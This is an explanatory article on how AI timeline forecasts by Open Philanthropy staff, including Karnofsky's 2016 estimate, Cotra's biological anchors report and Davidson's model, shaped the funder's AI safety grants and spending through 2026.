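# How Open Philanthropy's AI timelines shaped its AI safety grants

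## What is Open Philanthropy, and why would an AI forecast change its grants?

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaking organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana.

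The partnership began in 2011, when Tuna and Moskovitz were launching their foundation and asked for advice from GiveWell, an organisation that searches for the most effective charities. Their joint project, GiveWell Labs, could look into any cause anywhere, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and dropped the word "Project" in 2019. By mid-2025 it had directed more than $4 billion. For most of that time its people worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving as other donors became a significant source of funds. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that these donors gave over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, and that it expects the partnership with Good Ventures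 to grow as well.

Open Philanthropy compares causes by three tests. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness depends on how much philanthropic money the problem already attracts, since a dollar tends to achieve more where few others are giving. Tractability is how much more progress a funder's money could bring about. Timing affects these tests when a problem lies in the future, though none of them mentions it explicitly. If a danger is two centuries away, later generations have plenty of time to deal with it, and research done today may no longer apply by the time it arrives.

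Open Philanthropy never adopted an official AI forecast. Its *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* says that there is no "institutional view" on AI and that programme staff often disagree. The forecasts that matter here are those of individual staff members.

### Transformative AI, timelines and medians

The event they were forecasting has a name that the funder chose for its own purposes. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for many years. Because his definition leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed one, under which an AI system qualifies if it meets any of these conditions:

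- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of all wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The term is deliberately looser than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. A system could lack many human abilities and still be transformative. Transformative AI could therefore arrive in more ways, which matters when estimating its probability. But the size of the change is easy to underestimate, and Open Philanthropy later had to explain that it meant something much bigger than the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed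 at business conferences.

AI timelines are beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive. Forecasters usually state them as probabilities by date, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. The date at which the probability reaches 50% is the forecaster's median timeline.

### What a timeline can change

A funder can use an AI forecast to help decide whether to enter a field, how fast to spend, and which work to fund.

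Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant in August 2015. Its brief investigation that year, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judged it plausible that machines would perform most human cognitive tasks "some time this century". In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority. His reasons included a forecast for the next 20 years, this time with a probability. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, he called it a larger "bet" than the funder was making on any other focus area that year, chiefly in senior staff time. The forecast raised the priority of a field that the funder had already entered.

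How fast to give is a separate decision, because a foundation can believe in a cause and still keep its money invested. Good Ventures was doing roughly that in 2016. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that its yearly budget was 5% of available capital and that actual grants fell well short of it. One reason he thought saved money might do more good later was that transformative AI could come to look "more robustly imminent", with billions of dollars' worth of useful grants to make. By 2026, staff thought something like this had happened. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists shorter timelines first among its reasons for hurrying. It describes a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute, which the funder approved 12 days after the first conversation. It also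 gives a reason that has little to do with forecasts, which is that staff expected a wave of new philanthropic money and wanted organisations ready to use it.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, turned the question of pace into a calculation. They imagine a single funder who can invest money at interest or spend it on safety research and on influence over AI developers. Each extra dollar in a given year buys less than the one before, which favours spreading the money out, but money still in the bank when AGI arrives has done nothing to prepare for it. The funder chooses the schedule that maximises

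U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t, Q(t) is the chance that its arrival goes well given the preparations made by then, and d is a discount rate for other catastrophes. With the inputs they thought best, the optimal rate came out between 5% and 35% of capital a year for the rest of the 2020s, against at most 3% at the time.

For a safety problem of medium difficulty, their optimal spending rate was about 30% a year with a median forecast of 2030, 12% with 2040 and 10% with 2050. A funder therefore has little reason to spend faster if its median moves from 2050 to 2040, but strong reason if it then moves to 2030. The direction of this result is easier to trust than the figures, because the model has about 40 adjustable inputs and Cook, who supplied the estimates, had given some of them no more than five minutes' thought. The model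 also handles research by people outside the funder's circle poorly, which Cook and Corlouer consider most serious for long timelines.

There is also an argument for waiting to give even if AI is close. The philosopher Will MacAskill has suggested that money saved now could later pay for AI systems able to replace human researchers, and so achieve more. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence* replies that people may have lost much of their influence by then, and that giving now creates more giving opportunities over the next few years. Much depends on how much time passes between AI being able to do safety research and AI being beyond anyone's control.

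The clearest early case of a forecast affecting which work Open Philanthropy funded is OpenAI. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for what was then a non-profit laboratory, and Karnofsky joined its board. Open Philanthropy (2017) reasoned that its AI work would be "disproportionately important" if transformative AI came sooner than expected, within 20 years, and that OpenAI would probably then have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. A funder who expected no transformative AI before 2080 would have had much less reason to pay for a close relationship with one laboratory.

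The timeline was only part of the case for that grant. In the same write-up, the funder said that planning ten or more years ahead was very hard, and that it valued the partnership because this would help it respond to many different futures. Coefficient Giving has since gone further in dividing its work by timeline. Claire Zabel runs a team that plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while teams organised by theme hedge across a range of timelines.

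### How Karnofsky arrived at 10%

In a May 2016 post, Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly but not highly confident that a thorough investigation would support that estimate, and highly confident that it would support a probability of at least 1%. He also wrote in the post that there was "no solid basis" for estimating the probability.

Karnofsky first looked at surveys of experts and gave them little weight. The best one he could find, published by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2014, asked the most cited living AI scientists when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. For a 10% chance of this, the median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within his 20-year window. But he suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought. He also thought the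 answers could be wrong in either direction, because people who take an interest in such questions may be enthusiasts, while people who extrapolate from past progress may miss how much money and talent had recently entered the field.

Attempts to predict when computers would match the brain's processing power helped even less. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy, found that estimates of that power differed by many orders of magnitude.

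Karnofsky put much more weight on a long series of conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. The main question was how general the next advances in AI would be. If reading a paper, designing an experiment and writing up the result each need their own kind of algorithm, researchers have a vast number of separate problems to solve, and 20 years is a very short time. If a few methods work for most intellectual tasks, 20 years may not be so short.

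Karnofsky thought the evidence left both possibilities open, but deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had begun to favour general methods. In the ImageNet image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. Speech recognition had improved similarly, and in March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top Go players, in four games out of five.

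The advisers and three more early-career researchers then tried to list the "core open problems", meaning kinds of reasoning that people can do but that researchers had not yet reproduced. The list was not clearly long, and many of the problems looked as if they might share solutions. None clearly required decades of trial and error, as growing meat from stem cells might. Together, the participants' estimates suggested a probability of 10% or more.

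The forecast depended mostly on that last step, which outsiders could not check. Karnofsky did not publish the list or the individual estimates, and said he did not expect the post to convince people who had not taken part in the discussions. He acknowledged that the advisers were close friends, junior in their careers and unrepresentative of the field. The following year, Open Philanthropy disclosed on its OpenAI grant page that Amodei, by then a researcher at OpenAI, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

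In his favour, he said that a longer and more varied list of open problems, or lower estimates from the advisers, would have lowered the number. He also gave a 5% or lower chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same 20 years, so he was not assigning 10% to everything he couldn't rule out.

Without the forecast, Karnofsky wrote, AI risk "would probably still be a focus area", but Open Philanthropy would not have ranked it so highly. He explained in the companion post that philanthropy often takes decades to produce results, especially when a funder is helping a new field grow, so he regarded a 20-year window as urgent. The forecast weakened an objection he had once taken seriously, that early safety research would be wasted because transformative AI would use methods very different from current ones. If the technology might arrive within 20 years,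 some current methods could still be in use. He also dropped the objection because conversations about open technical problems had persuaded him that there was research worth doing whenever transformative AI arrived.

### A 10% chance is not a median

The 2016 case rests on the size of the stakes and doesn't require transformative AI to be likely by 2036. If transformative AI would rival the industrial revolution and hardly anyone is paying to prepare for it, a one-in-ten chance of it within 20 years can justify a large effort, even though that effort will probably turn out to have been early. Karnofsky thought transformative AI could quite plausibly be more than 100 years away. Muehlhauser gave a 70% interval of roughly 10 to 120 years for the related milestone in the Müller and Bostrom survey.

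The date by which a forecast gives AI a 10% chance can also be decades earlier than the median. In the Müller and Bostrom survey, the median answers were 2024 for a 10% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance; the mean answers were 2034 and 2072. Two people could agree on a 10% chance by 2036 but have medians of 2045 and 2100. If a critic had persuaded Karnofsky that 2100 was the better median, his argument for making AI a priority would still have held, as long as the 10% estimate did too.

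Deciding how fast to spend depends on more of the forecast's probability curve than deciding whether to fund AI safety does. Cook and Corlouer ask users of their model for two dates and a probability for each, because a median alone does not determine how much of the risk falls early. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, Open Philanthropy's best-known attempt at a fuller forecast, became famous for its median. A change in that median could be a good reason to spend faster or on different work, yet have little bearing on whether Open Philanthropy should have been funding AI safety at all.

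## What did Cotra forecast in 2020, and why did she shorten it in 2022?

In 2020 Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated a 50% chance that transformative AI would arrive by about 2050. Karnofsky's 10% estimate, published four years earlier, had come from private conversations, whereas Cotra's 169-page draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, came with a spreadsheet that let readers adjust its assumptions and see how the date changed. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040, mostly because she had revised her view of what an AI system would need to do to be transformative.

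### How the calculation works

Cotra counts AI as transformative if it makes economic growth about ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Because that is hard to forecast directly, she forecast when a developer could afford to train a single model that would have this effect if people ran copies of it everywhere. She told Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP in 2021 that transformative AI could arrive earlier if several specialised models together had the same effect first, or later if developers had enough computing power but lacked the right data.

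The calculation has five steps:

1. Estimate the training compute that such a model would need with the methods of 2020. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation.
2. Reduce that requirement each year to allow for algorithmic progress.
3. Project how many FLOP a dollar will buy each year.
4. Project the most that any developer will be willing to spend on one training run.
5. Find the first year in which the money buys enough compute.

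In symbols, the model becomes affordable in the first year t when

S(t) · H(t) ≥ R / A(t)

where S is spending in dollars, H is FLOP per dollar, R is the requirement with 2020 methods and A is the improvement in algorithms since 2020.

R is by far the most uncertain of these. Cotra gave it a probability distribution covering about 22 orders of magnitude. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the share of that distribution that falls within what a developer could afford by then.

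Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computation a transformative model would need to run. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had estimated that matching the brain would take about 1e15 (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) floating-point operations, or FLOP, per second. A synapse, the connection between two neurons, fires about once a second, and he counted each firing as one to ten operations. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much computation as the brain. She reasoned that the model could be a little less capable than a person, but would probably be less efficient, because things people design tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, as cameras are less efficient than eyes.

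Running a model of that size takes much less computation than training it. The computation needed for training depends heavily on what Cotra called the effective horizon length, which is how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on whether it did well. A language model gets feedback almost immediately after predicting the next word, while a model that plays ten-minute games and finds out only at the end whether it won needs far more computation for each piece of feedback.

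For her short-horizon case, Cotra used horizons from one second to 1,000 seconds, averaging about 32 seconds on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying 1e16 FLOP per second by 32 seconds and by about 22 trillion pieces of training data gives roughly 1e31 FLOP. The medium and long versions of this estimate use longer horizons, and the other three anchors use biology in different ways.

| Anchor | What the estimate assumes | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
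| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human lifetime | Training resembles one brain growing to adulthood | about 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | about 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | about 1e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after hours or days | about 1e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after weeks or years | 1e37 to 1e38 | 15% |
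| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all nervous systems since the first neurons | about 1e41 | 10% |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of the anchors would be enough. The brain uses about 1e24 FLOP in 30 years, but her figure for the lifetime anchor is much higher because she expected machine learning to be far less efficient than a child's learning.

She called the weights the most subjective part of the exercise, and most of her critics argued about them. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because models had always needed much more training than people to learn a task, and she gave the genome anchor little weight because hardly anyone built models that way. She also gave less weight to any possibility in which transformative AI would already be cheap to build, reasoning that if a million dollars were enough, somebody would probably have done it.

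As a check, Cotra tried weighting all six anchors equally, and then using only the three neural network anchors. The median hardly changed, but the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years changed much more. She told Filan that Open Philanthropy cared most about this early part of the distribution.

Her final forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance by about 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

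### One anchor, worked through

The short-horizon anchor shows how much the growth rates matter. Cotra started from 1e17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, so 1e31 FLOP would have cost $100 trillion, more than world GDP that year. She expected the amount of computation a dollar buys to double every two and a half years. At that rate, computation would be 16 times cheaper by 2030, and the same 1e31 FLOP would cost about $6 trillion.

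Much of the remaining gain has to come from algorithmic progress. Cotra's assumption is equivalent to improvement of about 30% a year, or roughly 14-fold over ten years. At 200% a year, which is close to what researchers later measured, it would be about 59,000-fold. But Cotra also capped total algorithmic progress on this anchor at about 100-fold.

| Algorithmic progress, 2020 to 2030 | Requirement in 2030 (FLOP) | Cost at Cotra's projected 2030 prices |
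| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% a year | 7e29 | about $450 billion |
| 200% a year, with the cap | 1e29 | about $60 billion |
| 200% a year, without the cap | 1.7e26 | about $100 million |

Progress takes between 17 and 18 years to reach the cap at 30% a year, but just over four years at 200% a year. Entering the faster rate in the 2020 spreadsheet without changing the cap would have cut the 2030 cost about sevenfold. Removing the cap as well would have cut it by a factor of more than 4,000.

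### Why Cotra moved her median to 2040

In 2020 Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 15%. In her 2022 update she raised it to 35%, and gave a 15% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Going from 15% to 35% roughly triples the odds, so she was treating what she had learned since 2020 as about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

Cotra's main reason for shortening her forecast was that she had lowered the bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model able to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most machine learning research would be enough. If human researchers were ten years from building an AI scientist, AI developers that made the field ten times faster would cut that to about one year. Automating one field should also take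 a smaller model than automating all of them, and programming is an unusually good field to start with, because there is so much code to train on and the code contains much of the reasoning behind it.

This weakened her main argument for long horizons. She had thought a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person, and that training a model to do so would take a great deal of compute. By 2022 she had seen little evidence that the compute required was falling. But a model that speeds up AI research may not need to learn that efficiently, since it can work on tasks close to those it trained on, and later models can be the ones that learn efficiently. Cotra therefore put more weight on short horizons. She also added a possibility that requires even less compute, in which developers scale up language models to about the size of a brain. That implies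 a horizon of about one second, compared with an average of 32 seconds in her short-horizon anchor.

She also stopped assuming that research progress would continue at its historical rate. If AI products made money, companies would invest more in chips and algorithms, and early AI systems would do some of the research. Both would speed up progress.

Smaller changes also shortened Cotra's forecast. Deep learning had not stalled between 2020 and 2022, as it could have. Models had improved faster than forecasters expected on some benchmarks, mainly tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Cotra had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Correcting that error was equivalent to about eight years of the price falls she had projected.

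She also listed two considerations that favored longer timelines, though she considered them much weaker. Companies had done less than she expected to turn language models into useful products. The 2022 "Chinchilla" research had also found that a model of a given size needs more training data than suggested by the earlier work she had relied on.

Some readers thought Cotra had the effect of Chinchilla backwards, because they didn't see how a way to get better results from the same compute could delay transformative AI. The finding implies a delay only if the required model size is fixed by an estimate based on the brain, because training a model of that size on more data takes more compute. If a smaller model trained on more data would be enough, it implies an earlier date.

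Readers also questioned why the new forecast implied a 3.75% chance of transformative AI each year between 2036 and 2040, but only 1% a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that spending on AI was growing too fast to last, so the yearly chance should fall once that growth slowed. One reader accepted this but pointed out that she would need to be very sure the slowdown would come around 2040 to justify such a sudden drop.

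Cotra described putting numbers on timelines as "a kind of insane and stressful exercise". She suspected that she was revising her forecast too slowly, because a large change would make her earlier work look less reasonable. But most of her friends believed in short timelines, and a short timeline also made her career choice look better.

Cotra's reasons for shortening her forecast did not include the rate of past algorithmic progress. A commenter raised what proved to be an important question, whether she still thought algorithms took two and a half years to double in efficiency when newer data suggested one year.

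### Does the brain tell us anything about AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2021 that the whole approach was a mistake. AI systems don't work the way brains do, he said, so the amount of computation that a brain or evolution used is no guide to how much an AI system will need. He also expected researchers to discover new methods that couldn't be represented as a steady percentage improvement in the old ones. No amount of money would have bought a working aeroplane in 1900, but by 1920 people were building them.

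This led him to expect AI earlier than Cotra did. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s to succeed, someone would probably find better ones first.

Cotra argued for using biology because she thought the alternatives were worse. Many people forecast AI by extrapolating from how impressive it has become, but they disagree about what to measure. She told Filan she had heard both that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and was therefore 1,000 years away, and that it could already see, hear, move and use language and was therefore only a couple of years away. Counting FLOP at least gives people a common scale. She never claimed that the scale was precise, and thought readers of her report should remain very uncertain.

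The blogger Scott Alexander revisited the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and thought Cotra had mostly been right about method. AI had improved because developers built bigger data centres and used them more efficiently, and effective compute (computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) had remained a good measure of progress. The new kind of method that Yudkowsky expected had not appeared. But Alexander thought Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI before 2050, because it could come early in two ways and one of them, fast progress with existing methods, was happening.

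Alexander also found that the forecast barely changes if you remove all the odder anchors and keep only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. This addresses objections to the evolution anchor in particular, but not Yudkowsky's more basic doubt that brain size is relevant.

I think his objection is strongest against the precise date. One person who replaced each parameter in the spreadsheet with his own estimate in the early 2020s remembers getting a median of around 2030. The brain estimate was compatible with both 2030 and 2050, so which date came out depended on the assumptions about growth.

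### Which assumptions were wrong

Alexander graded Cotra's inputs using a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared them with data the research group Epoch AI had collected since 2020. Cotra had come close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. She had not accounted for training runs getting longer. Her large error was on algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had forecast. Altogether, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she had expected. If growth stayed constant, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude would take almost 22 years to close at the rate she expected, but less than 12 at the actual rate.

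Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They measured how much computation it took to match the 2012 performance of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and found that the amount halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Later research instead indicated that algorithms were improving much faster at the frontier than at matching AlexNet, which had become an easy task with few improvements left to find.

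Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist cited this at the time as an example of how a complicated forecast can depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the forecast was too confident because Cotra had used single values, rather than ranges, for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices. Her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the typical forecast of early 2026.

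Alexander concluded that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. For at least the short-horizon anchor, that correction also means removing the 100-fold cap. Those expectations are other forecasters' beliefs, which are weaker evidence than the measured growth rates.

Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, had published a different kind of correction in 2023. His model kept Cotra's idea of a compute requirement but calculated progress from the money and labour going into research. As AI systems take over more tasks, they add to the labour available for improving chips and algorithms, which leads to better AI systems that take over still more tasks. Including this feedback, which Cotra had described in words in her 2022 update, moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

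Davidson had kept a slow rate of algorithmic progress, however. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the median moved to 2030.

### Cotra's forecasts since 2022

Cotra has continued to shorten her timelines, although she now usually forecasts more specific events than transformative AI. In October 2025 she told the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that AI able to beat the best human experts at any task done remotely on a computer would probably arrive in the early 2030s. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation published by the magazine Asterisk, she said that AI able to sustain itself without people was more likely than not within ten years. The other participant, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, gave a median of 50 years, mainly because robots and factories take so long to build.

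These dates aren't directly comparable with 2050 and 2040. In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), Cotra wrote that when people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median timeline. She distinguished the point at which AI could make any progress on AI research without people from the later point at which losing the AI systems would slow research more than losing the people. In April 2026 she expected AI to reach the first within a couple of years, and thought the second could follow a couple of years after that.

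Cotra's short-range forecasts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best AI agents would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By March, the estimated task length for a new model was about 12 hours, up from five. The estimate was very uncertain, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

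The largest change came in November, with *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Cotra now works at METR but did not work on this assessment. METR found that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and that AI automation was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. The published version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic had removed, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

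In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much more research labour it would take to double the overall pace of AI progress. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times faster. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and computing power stays the same, the pace of algorithmic improvement grows only with the square root of labour, so this speedup would take about four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten times because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

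If that acceleration feeds on itself, she wrote, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation depends on AI continuing to speed up research faster than the remaining problems get harder. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separated this question from how soon AI will automate the research. He updated strongly towards earlier automation, but only moderately towards the view that progress would then keep accelerating without more computing power.

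## Did these forecasts decide how much was spent on AI safety?

In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of letting bad forecasts control its money. He wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky 2025) that the funder had settled on a median timeline of about 30 years and a low probability that AI would ruin the world. His examples were Cotra's 2020 report and one by Joe Carlsmith, who put the risk at about 5%. He made the same charge against effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, and especially its Oxford branch.

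Yudkowsky had a stake in this because he co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which sought grants from Open Philanthropy. He recalled its staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's views were representative, and that MIRI should address them if it wanted funding.

He invited insiders to prove him wrong, but only by showing that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the risk had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. He didn't count internal debate or a public statement that there was a 10% chance by 2036, which he compared to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it would go down within a week.

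Some respondents accepted part of the criticism. In the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin fairly summarized Open Philanthropy's beliefs around 2020. Shah had worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded.

Others remembered shorter timelines. Will MacAskill said that in 2017 many people, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, asked eight staff of the university's Future of Humanity Institute for their forecasts that year. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of the group was 2034. These forecasts are good evidence against Yudkowsky's description of Oxford, but the researchers who made them did not decide Open Philanthropy's grants.

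### Planning for early arrival

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, an AI safety lab funded by Open Philanthropy, argued that the median had mattered much less than Yudkowsky thought. Many Open Philanthropy staff believed they could do more good in futures where AI arrived soon and was dangerous, so they looked for grants that would help in those futures. He had the impression that most of the AI safety money went to such work, though he wasn't sure how to measure this. He thought Open Philanthropy would have made very different grants if it had simply assumed that AI was more than 30 years away and probably safe.

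A simple sum shows how this could work. Suppose transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, and that a grant does five times as much good if it does, perhaps because fewer other people have had time to prepare. If the grant does one unit of good when AI arrives late, the contributions to its expected value are:

- early arrival: 0.2 × 5 = 1.0
- late arrival: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

Early arrival accounts for 56% of the value even though it is less likely. A funder with these beliefs should choose grants mainly for how well they would work if AI arrived early, even if its median forecast is decades away.

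The result depends heavily on both numbers. If p is the chance of early arrival, a grant must do (1 − p)/p times as much good if AI arrives early as if it arrives late for early arrival to supply half the grant's expected value. Cotra's 2020 report put the chance of arrival by 2036 at 18% as a best guess, 2% on conservative assumptions and 45% on aggressive ones, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

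| Chance of early arrival | Whose figure | How many times as much good the grant must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | Cotra's report, conservative | 49 |
| 10% | Karnofsky, 2016 | 9 |
| 18% | Cotra's report, best guess | 4.6 |
| 45% | Cotra's report, aggressive | 1.2 |

Nobody in the discussion estimated the multiplier, which must also differ from grant to grant. For example, a fellowship that takes eight years to produce a senior researcher does less good if transformative AI arrives in three.

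The sum is also more useful for choosing among AI grants than for deciding how much to spend on AI altogether. In the example, the grant is worth 1.8 units, but it would be worth 1.4 at a 10% chance of early arrival and 3.0 at 50%. A funder who moved from 10% to 50% should value the same grant about twice as highly relative to, say, a grant for malaria nets. So Shlegeris could be right about which work Open Philanthropy chose even if Yudkowsky is right that longer timelines held down total spending on AI.

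### What Karnofsky believed, and what he did about it

Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI risk work from 2016 to 2022, wrote in the same discussion that in November 2021, and broadly for several years before, he put the chance at 10% or more by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. His median was later than Cotra's, which fits Yudkowsky's recollection that leaders who disagreed with her tended to have longer timelines. Karnofsky now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031. He accepted that his earlier forecast might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was.

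But Karnofsky denied that a poor forecast is enough to show that the decisions were poor. A trader can decide whether to buy a stock, and how to hedge the risk, without working out the probability of every future price. He said that he had spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years, and that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had seemed plenty of reason for urgency.

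He also thought following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions. Many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy. He remembered some of them treating the amount given away as a number to maximise, and said he wouldn't want more of that attitude even if AGI were a year away.

Karnofsky gave this account of his own work years later, but the 2017 OpenAI grant supports it, since Open Philanthropy justified that grant partly by the chance that advanced AI would arrive early. The grant was substantial and came well before ChatGPT, but it doesn't quite meet Yudkowsky's test, because the people who approved it were acting on a possibility and may still have had long median timelines.

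Open Philanthropy was also paying for research that pointed to earlier dates. Davidson published his model two months after ChatGPT came out. Someone who helped build the model said its basic argument was in place by December 2021 and the report was nearly final before ChatGPT's release. So the report's timing is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy was waiting for short timelines to become respectable.

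### Do grantees tell a funder what it wants to hear?

Yudkowsky replied that a funder's beliefs affect the research it gets, even if it sincerely tries to prepare for AI arriving early. If staff tell applicants that AI is probably far off and probably won't kill everyone, but that they would like some papers just in case, he expects the papers to do more harm than good. Some researchers would never apply or would be turned down, and others would go along with the funder, "knowing implicitly where their bread is buttered". He didn't estimate how much each of these effects mattered.

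Shah said that Open Philanthropy had worked hard to avoid this. He once asked a staff member for their view on a question, and was frustrated when they declined to answer because they didn't want grantees to adapt their work to the funder's opinions. He conceded that researchers might have conformed anyway. Some communities had certainly deferred to Open Philanthropy, he said, though he guessed that this was more because of its reputation for good thinking than its money. His experience differs from Yudkowsky's, but staff may not have treated every grantee the same way.

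Yudkowsky offered superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, as an example of experts adapting to a funder. He said they had given AI a 1% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did win one by then. Another participant objected that the tournament report implied at least 5%, and that the superforecasters expected much slower progress than Open Philanthropy did. In 2022 they predicted that the largest training runs of 2024 would cost $35 million, whereas Cotra's report had projected runs costing $1 billion by 2025. If they had been trying to agree with Open Philanthropy, their forecasts would have been more accurate.

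Yudkowsky suggested that the superforecasters might have sensed that Open Philanthropy secretly wanted to hear that its timelines were too short. He cited an Open Philanthropy essay contest in which, he said, all the prize money had gone to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk. His theory is very hard to test because it can explain both forecasters who agree with the funder and forecasters who don't. He conceded that he should give somewhat more weight to the possibility that superforecasters were simply bad at predicting AI.

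### How much Open Philanthropy spent

If a forecast controlled the budget, it should have affected total spending, whatever its effect on researchers. Two sets of figures are available for recent years, and they cover different things.

| Kind of work | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical AI safety research | $46 million | $157 million | no total yet |
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |

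The figures for technical research come from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger. A year earlier, he put the 2024 figure at roughly $50 million. Coefficient Giving published the wider totals later in 2026. On the wider measure, spending is on course to roughly triple from 2025 to 2026. Comparing $157 million in 2025 with $1 billion in 2026 would wrongly suggest a sixfold increase, because the two figures use different measures.

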